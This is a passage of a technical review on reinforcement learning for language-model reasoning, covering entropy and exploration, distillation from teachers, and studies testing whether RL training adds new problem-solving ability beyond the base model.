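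Few remedies have results outside the Qwen family. In Punjwani and Goldblum's tests on Qwen and Ministral models, DAPO was the strongest of three standard methods, and their separate explorer improved on it in both families. On a ByteDance model, Pass@k training followed by ordinary training beat ordinary training alone by only 0.7 points. Resetting the reference model delayed a plateau but didn't prevent it. Larger groups and hints look promising, but researchers tested each on only one model.

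### Variety of wording and variety of method

Entropy mostly measures variation in wording. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains 100 places where the model chooses evenly between "so" and "thus", and one place where it chooses evenly between algebra and geometry. The 100 wording choices add 0.069 to the average entropy per token, while the choice between algebra and geometry adds 0.0007. A method could therefore double a model's entropy without producing any new ideas.

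A small change in wording can also lead to a different solution. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that training makes a model favor one opening token, even though unlikely openings, such as "Convert", can lead to the same correct answer. Varying the first token produces different attempts with little extra compute, but someone still has to check whether they use different methods.

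Several measures come closer to capturing differences in method. Chen and colleagues counted the different final answers among wrong attempts and found that the number stayed about the same under ordinary training. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) measures variety in equations separately from variety in text, and found that two methods meant to encourage exploration produced less of both than plain GRPO. For agents, developers can count distinct sequences of queries. Zhang and colleagues used learned counts in tree search, which estimate familiarity from internal representations. In one of their examples, the counts were similar for two wordings of the same derivation and different for another method.

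For mathematics, the most direct test of variety is to collect 16 correct attempts at each of about 50 problems and have a grader sort them by their main idea, with a person checking a sample. The test measures the chance that two random attempts at the same problem use different methods. If 12 attempts at a problem use substitution, 3 use symmetry and 1 uses induction, that chance is 43%. If all 16 use substitution, the chance is zero, even if the wording differs.

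### What to log and what to try

Developers should log these from the first step:

- average entropy on a fixed set of problems;
- the shares of groups that are all right, all wrong and mixed;
- the share of attempts that reach the length limit, and the share that give a readable final answer;
- pass@1 and pass@64 on held-out problems, every 100 steps or so;
- variety of method, at the start and whenever progress stops.

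No experiment has established thresholds that suit every model, so these are starting points. When entropy falls below a quarter of its initial value, developers should check the other measures, because Cui and colleagues' models had made most of their gains by then. Low entropy alone doesn't justify intervening while scores are rising. Developers should make a change when pass@1 has not risen for 200 steps and fewer than a quarter of groups are mixed. If the share of readable answers drops suddenly, they should stop training immediately and return to an earlier checkpoint.

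A pass@k curve that no longer rises with $k$ is another warning sign. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports analogy problems on which most trained models scored about 85% whether they had 1 attempt or 128. Such a model solves each problem nearly always or nearly never, so its attempts at a similar problem would earn almost identical rewards, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

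The cheapest remedies should come first:

1. If most uniform groups are all right, switch to harder problems, including ones from a proposer. More exploration would be wasted.
2. Raise the upper clipping limit to about 0.28 and drop uniform groups. If there is a KL penalty, reset its reference or remove it.
3. For problems where every attempt fails, sample about 256 attempts once. If a few succeed, use larger groups for those problems only. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 128 contains a success 72% of the time.
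4. If none succeed and a written solution exists, add the shortest hint that produces a success, and train on the problem with and without it.
5. If the model succeeds but nearly always by the same method, try a stage of pass@k training followed by ordinary training.
6. If that fails, train a separate explorer with a novelty bonus. Tree search, which costs more, can wait until after this.

Developers should compare each change with the old method at an equal number of generated tokens. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) offers a quick test that does not rely on entropy. Both methods attempt the same problems, and developers count how many uniform groups become mixed under the new method and how many mixed groups become uniform. If 120 groups become mixed and 130 become uniform, the change has made the attempts different without giving the model more to learn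 from.

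## How much each attempt teaches, and learning from a teacher

Hints and larger groups of attempts help a model reach a correct answer. But the verifier gives each attempt a single score, which is the only feedback on thousands of tokens. A stronger model can give feedback on every token, and so can the same model once it has seen the answer.

### One mark per attempt

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit if both outcomes were equally likely, and less if one of them was expected. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, each mark carries on average at most

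$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer and gains $-\log_2 p$ bits:

| Success rate | Bits from a right-or-wrong mark | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

The formula does not depend on the attempt's length. A 10,000-token attempt with an even chance of success yields at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

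An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is consistent with this. LoRA freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. The experiment used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each, so the marks carried at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. Training 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised training on large datasets, the smallest sets of added parameters did worse than training the whole model.

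The bound limits how much information the marks can give, but a little information can change the model's behavior a lot. Twenty bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million, so a few marks can bring out a good strategy that the base model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, adds that these few bits all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. It also notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains within ten steps, and that fine-tuning on a model's own correct attempts works less well despite giving a signal at every token. The bound matters more when the model has to learn much more, such as a language from scratch, which nobody could teach it with right-or-wrong marks.

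### Sharing the credit among tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not the token helped. Jang explains that long answers make this worse because the update adds up one term per token, and its variance includes a contribution from every pair of tokens. An answer ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. Separate rewards for each token would reduce the variance, because each token would get credit only for rewards that came after it, but there is no good way to score individual tokens. Step graders and tree search assign credit to longer stretches, but they require an extra model or more sampling.

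Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, tried to do without either. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and their method gives a token more weight if training is making the text after it more probable. Because developers reuse each batch of attempts for several updates, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ soon differs from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote them. For token $t$ in an attempt with advantage $A$, FIPO computes

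$$F_t = \sum_{k \ge t} 2^{-(k-t)/32}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)}, \qquad A_t = A \times \text{clip}\big(e^{F_t},\,1,\,1.2\big)$$

A later token's influence halves with every 32 tokens of distance. If $A$ is 1 and $F_t$ is 0.1, the token's advantage becomes 1.11. If $F_t$ is 0.5, the advantage is capped at 1.2, and if $F_t$ is negative, it stays at 1. The sum skips any token whose probability has risen by more than a set factor, typically 10 or higher. Without that filter, training collapsed around step 70.

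Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with FIPO on DAPO's problems. FIPO averaged 56% on the 2024 AIME, with a peak of 58%, compared with 50% for DAPO. On the 2025 exam, it scored 43% to DAPO's 38%. These higher scores came with longer answers, which grew to over 10,000 tokens, while DAPO's leveled off at about 4,000. The evidence covers only one model and only mathematics.

FIPO's weights come from the policy's own recent changes, which result from the same marks, so the method spreads each mark more selectively but adds no information to it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way lag behind models that learn from a larger teacher.

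### Copying a teacher's solutions

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs. In the simplest form, the teacher writes solutions and the student imitates them by supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on the 2024 AIME after training on solutions to 400,000 problems. Returns diminish quickly, and by extrapolation, reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

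The student also practices only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training included no example of how to recover, and its later steps drift further from the training data. It can pick up the teacher's confident style without the accuracy.

### Having the teacher score the student's attempts

*On-policy distillation* avoids this mismatch. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it once and reports the probability it would have given each token. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence:

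$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.06 has an advantage of −2.3, while a token that the student gave 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.9 has an advantage of +0.59. The method needs no answer checker and can score incomplete attempts. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from that reasoning.

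The best-known evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which started both methods from a student that had already copied teacher solutions:

| Stage added after copying | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

Thinking Machines Lab then raised its own student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that reaching 70% by copying more solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write those solutions is included.

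Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about learning from a teacher. They counted every arithmetic operation in training, including the teacher's. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes 2.6 times as much computation as under GRPO. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4%, while a student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after about 76 times as much computation. GRPO also did better on held-out problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved, although these should have favored learning from the teacher. Students with outside teachers also wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit.

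Distillation from an outside teacher beat GRPO in one setting, mathematics with a single attempt per problem, but had no advantage on code. The different starting points do not fully explain the conflict with Qwen3's result, because GRPO also beat distillation when Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on worked solutions. They tested only student models with at most 8 billion parameters and only the basic version of the loss. Until the conflict is resolved, developers should not count on a tenfold saving.

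In their tests, distillation worked reliably when the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO. On mathematics, the student matched that copy's accuracy with 50 times less computation than GRPO had needed. This doesn't reduce the total computation, since the copy must be trained first, but it can merge specialized models with little extra computation. Liu and colleagues trained separate math and code models with GRPO and then distilled both into one student, which added 5.2% to the computation. The whole process matched GRPO on mixed problems with 42% less computation.

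### Distillation as preparation

Those comparisons treat distillation as a substitute for reinforcement learning. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, instead used it as a first stage. They prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks:

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
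|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Copying teacher solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

On-policy distillation barely changed the initial score but added 7.3 points to the final one. Copying gave the highest initial score but the lowest final one, probably because it made the model too certain. At words that often mark a turn in the reasoning, the model's entropy was 0.24 after copying, compared with 1.05 after on-policy distillation. On twenty vision-language benchmarks, on-policy distillation led direct reinforcement learning by only 1.3 points, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for the distillation stage.

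The choice of loss also affects the results. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on one of the continuations to which the teacher gives high probability, while forward KL penalizes it for giving low probability to any of them. In the vision-language tests, training with forward KL gave scores 0.5 points lower than reverse KL before reinforcement learning, but 1.9 points higher afterward.

### When the student is its own teacher

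Distillation pulls the student toward the teacher's behavior, including its errors. A student can end up slightly ahead of its teacher. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the student scored 51% and the teacher 40%, but they could not explain why. Developers of the strongest models have no better model to use as a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut for teaching them, so someone still has to find the strategies before they can be taught.

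*Self-distillation* tries to escape this limit by giving the teacher more information instead of more ability. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model makes an attempt, then reads it again alongside an error message or a correct attempt from the same group. Each token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

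where $f$ is the added information. This uses text that GRPO ignores. An error message that names the faulty line says far more than a mark of 0.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only added information was another correct attempt, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. The gains in programming were larger for larger models, probably because the method depends on a model's ability to understand its mistakes once it sees the feedback.

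Self-distillation can reduce accuracy in mathematics. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. A model that can see the full solution expresses less uncertainty. On 100 problems, it used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 times without the solution, and its answers were a seventh as long. The student learns this confident style but doesn't have the solution at test time.

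Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers can still lower its score. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, its AIME score fell to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers it had written without help, the score was 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar drop, from 50% to 30%, after fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. Kim and colleagues think self-distillation succeeds in chemistry because the problems are less varied, so the model rarely needs to reconsider.

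The same problem is more extreme for agents that search the web. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, by Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), a model needed 17.7 turns on average to answer a question, but only 2.4 when it had the answer and supporting evidence. Training the model to match its informed version made it stop searching too early, and it did worse than when trained with GRPO.

Their remedy rewards or penalizes an attempt based on its final result, and uses the informed version only to adjust the size of the penalty at each step of a failed attempt. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, a step that is twice as likely under the informed version gets −0.29, while a step that is less likely gets a larger penalty, up to a cap. With Qwen3-8B, 100 training steps of this method matched or beat 200 of GRPO.

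### When to distill first

Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning should distill first if they have a clearly stronger teacher, preferably from the same model family. The student should write the attempts, and forward KL is the better loss to try first. If the teacher's token probabilities are not available, developers can train the student to copy the teacher's solutions instead, but they should run a short trial to confirm that this helps the later reinforcement learning.

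They should go straight to reinforcement learning if they have no such teacher, or if they can run only one of the two stages and the model already produces a mix of right and wrong attempts. For a model that needs several skills, training a specialist in each and then merging them is worth trying. Self-distillation suits narrow tasks with informative error messages. On varied problems that require long reasoning, using the verifier to set the direction of each update is safer.

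A trial using a few percent of the budget can test the choice. It should compare accuracy after a short run of reinforcement learning, because the model that is best before this stage may not be best after it. If answers keep growing toward the length limit during distillation, developers should stop and try a teacher closer to the student.

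## Testing whether training added ability

Reinforcement learning may enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Either change raises accuracy on single attempts, so researchers try to distinguish them by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems. They have disagreed about the results since 2025. The answer affects how developers should allocate computation, because if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, new abilities have to come from better pretraining or from a teacher.

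### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of 10 problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves 6 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 4. The pass@k formula gives these averages:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The base model solves more problems than the trained model when both get at least nine attempts at each problem. Training made the model far more reliable on six problems but left it unable to solve four that it could solve before.

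Here, a model is "unable" to solve a problem if it fails within a realistic number of attempts, usually 128 to 1,024. No finite test can show that it would never succeed, because a model that gives every text some tiny probability would eventually write any solution.

### The case that training only sharpens

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other Qwen models on programming and problems with images. They used values of $k$ up to 128 on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others, including the 2024 AIME.

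The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. Even the models trained with DAPO and a similar recipe, one of which started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME, eventually fell behind. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run over time:

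| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the loss in pass@256 therefore came from continuing to train after most of the gain in pass@1 had been made.

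By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$, which suggests that the teacher had given it solutions it could not find alone. Raising the RL-trained models' sampling temperature until their entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

A smaller experiment is consistent with this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

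Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' solutions already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence is thin, because they showed that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers on only two AIME problems. Their runs were also short and used only 8 attempts per problem, and they leave open whether much larger runs would behave differently.

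### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A high pass@1024 can therefore come partly from guessing, and the weaker model benefits more.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before the answer, are right. If 3 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer, all through faulty reasoning, pass@1024 is 1 and CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

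They applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and the version trained with DAPO, using an 8B reasoning model as the judge. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another easy benchmark, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

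The result depends on the grader. Graders are least reliable on right answers with bad reasoning, and this one might reject a sound but terse solution from the base model while accepting a fuller one from the trained model. Wen and colleagues judged each solution several times and read some of the disputed cases themselves. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand, and their results favor the base model. It produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. Neither team checked enough AIME solutions by hand to settle how often the base models reach right answers by guessing.

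Programming avoids this difficulty, since a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that two models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B beat it on programming problems even at large $k$, but Yue and colleagues had found that the curves crossed for other programming models. The result seems to depend on the training recipe and the difficulty of the problems. In one of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, the models differed at large $k$ only on the medium and hard problems.

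Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, sound attempts have a positive advantage on average. But training stops favoring sound reasoning once every answer is right. After 400 steps of DAPO, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

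### Gains hidden by losses

Average pass@k can fall even if training teaches a model to solve new problems, because the model may get worse at other problems by a larger amount. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary training makes this likely. If 1 of 8 attempts at a problem succeeds, the success rate is probably around 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 almost exactly at 1. Further updates on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on a few solutions.

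Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When they updated the model only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on hard benchmarks. (GRPO would skip such problems. Here every failure counted as −1, so training pushed the model away from what it had tried.) A refined version of this method had these pass@256 scores:

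| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| Refined method | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

The method clearly prevents losses, but the evidence that it adds ability is weaker. The only sizable gain is three AIME problems, and the model tested is the one whose scores rise even with random rewards.

Chance can also make an ability the base model already had look new. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. It would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256, without any training. Any test that selects problems because the base model failed them therefore needs a second set of attempts from the base model for comparison.

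### Problems that base models fail

Popular benchmarks leave little room to show new ability, because base models already solve almost all of their problems within 1,024 attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that base models fail. They started with 53,682 high-school competition problems and removed any that had hard-to-check answers, that a 7B reasoning model solved within 16 attempts, or whose stored answers stronger models could not confirm. They then gave 21 models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. The benchmark has 181 problems that at least one model failed, including 41 that all 11 base models failed. The problems are not especially hard by human standards, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

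For each trained model, the last column shows how many of its starting model's failures it solved within 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Training | Starting model failed | Now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
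| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The two Nemotron models come from ProRL and differ in how long they were trained, so comparing them tests whether more steps bring new ability. The model from the longer run solved 11 of the 115 problems and the other solved 9, a difference too small to mean much. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's developers reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. Ring-Zero's early rise in pass@1024 is more encouraging, though it too comes from one model.

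Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its developers controlled entropy and sampled at a higher temperature. The distilled models did far better than Skywork-OR1, but they started from different base models and had a much stronger teacher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that small models can learn these solutions but reinforcement learning usually fails to find them.

### Combining known skills

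With a benchmark, nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled for this by inventing the skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, under meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes vowels and another reverses the string, so applying both changes "tihess" to "thss" and then to "ssht". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on single functions, pairs, or a mixture, and tested it on combinations of functions that this stage had left out.

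Training on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more functions. Training that included pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. With fine-tuning on correct attempts at the same pairs, accuracy on problems with three functions never exceeded 2.6%.

The pass@k curves explain part of the dispute. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve, the trained model's lead shrank as $k$ grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies saw only sharpening because they tested models on problems the models could already solve.

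The skill carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. A model that already knew the basic operations improved from about 17% to 35% on puzzles with three numbers after reinforcement learning on strings alone. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that they could solve larger puzzles and build expressions with shapes absent from training.

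Other experiments show limits to this result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that training must include combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that finding, because reinforcement learning extended a model from two-part problems to longer ones only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, training on problems of three to five parts brought no improvement, even though the model knew each part. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise found that fine-tuning determined how many steps a model could combine, and that reinforcement learning preserved this number without increasing it.

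The conflict with *Select and Improve* most likely comes from how often the model succeeds at first. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some combinations and began with the easiest kind, so it earned rewards. A model that starts on three-part problems without ever having combined two skills may earn none. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this explanation, because training taught a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) created those first successes by using a teacher's help on a few problems just beyond the model's ability. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did.

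Developers can therefore include combined problems from the start. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training a 4B model on these pairs raised its accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training only on the separate skills may not teach a model to combine them.

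### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

All these studies start from existing base models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own so they could vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They chose chess because a program can check every move and even small models learn to play.

Their models had from 5 million to 1 billion parameters and went through three stages:

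1. Pretraining on up to 54 billion tokens of human games, written as moves with no commentary.
2. Fine-tuning on chess puzzles. The model learned to write out several possible continuations, which an earlier model had sampled, and then choose one.
3. GRPO on more puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

They ran the last stage on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. The results fit this law:

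$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used for reinforcement learning. $L$ is the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting moves from games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference value of $10^{20}$ operations.

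The first term sets the level, and the second adds $g$ for each tenfold increase in $C$. If $f$ is 60% and $g$ is 8 points, the law predicts 60% at $10^{20}$ operations, 52% at $10^{19}$ and 44% at $10^{18}$.

Pretraining affected both terms. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and at $10^{20}$ operations the rankings by loss and by score matched almost perfectly (an absolute correlation of 0.99). Models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster (a correlation of 0.84). Model size affected the speed of improvement less than the number of tokens did.

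Shen and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning gains little from a weak start. As the budget grows, pretraining has diminishing returns and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. Under the law they fitted across model sizes, it is about 20% when the best size is 50 million parameters and 28% when the best size is 680 million.

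That advice applies to pass@1. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. The law also describes only the period before scores level off, so it can't predict a model's final limit.

Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often brought correct moves that had a probability below 5% into the top three and strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. This mixture explains how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 does not. After training, the models also considered more alternatives but looked hardly any further ahead, and they still did poorly on continuations longer than five moves.

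These results partly support both sides. The model can already play a move that has a 4% chance, and in 64 attempts it would have a 93% chance of playing it at least once. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, each attempt has a 0.0064% chance of success, and 1,024 attempts would have only a 6% chance of solving it. By making each rare move common, training can let the model solve puzzles that repeated sampling would almost never have solved, without teaching it any new moves.

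To check whether their findings held in mathematics, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints and trained them with reinforcement learning in the same way. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster improvement. The check used only one model size, so it did not test how best to divide the budget. Shen and colleagues warn against applying the exact figures to language models, which have a far larger vocabulary and less exact rewards.

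### What frontier systems did in 2026

Much larger systems solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. They could not have memorized the solutions, so these results show that current systems can produce new mathematics.

The results don't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues' claim is about how a trained model compares with its own base model, and no one has published that comparison for these systems. When a system can make many attempts and a proof checker can pick out the correct one, a high pass@k is nearly as useful as a high pass@1.

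OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they use reinforcement learning, but neither has described the rewards and training problems behind its strongest models in as much detail as DeepSeek did for R1. If Shen and colleagues' law holds at the scale of these models, part of their success may come from better pretraining, which raises what reinforcement learning can achieve. The small-model studies used too little computation to establish a limit on what frontier training can do.

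### A test procedure

Developers can test their own training run as follows:

1. Collect at least 200 problems that appeared after the base model's training data ended, or have a program generate them. Most should be problems the base model rarely solves.
2. Sample 1,024 attempts at each problem from the base model and from the trained model, with the same tools and length limit. Give the base model a prompt and temperature that suit it. Then sample the base model a second time.
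3. Inspect the answer checker's rejections. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found checkers that read only the first boxed answer and so missed later corrections, which can make a solved problem look unsolved.
4. For every problem that only one model solved, have a grader check the reasoning and a person read at least one accepted solution, without knowing which model wrote it.
5. Compare the models at equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of attempts. If the base model's answers average 1,000 tokens and the trained model's 8,000, then 128 attempts from the trained model cost as much as 1,024 from the base model.
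6. Spend the same training computation on alternatives, such as fine-tuning on correct attempts, and include a run with random rewards.
7. Repeat the test with at least two other model families and several random seeds.

The report should count gains and losses separately, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend. Suppose the base model solves 150 of 200 problems and the trained model solves 145, including 12 that the base model missed. The average fell by 2.5 points, which combines 12 gains with 17 losses. If the base model is sampled again and solves 5 of the 50 problems it first missed, chance could account for about 5 of the 12 gains and training for about 7. The second sample can be used to correct the losses in a similar way.

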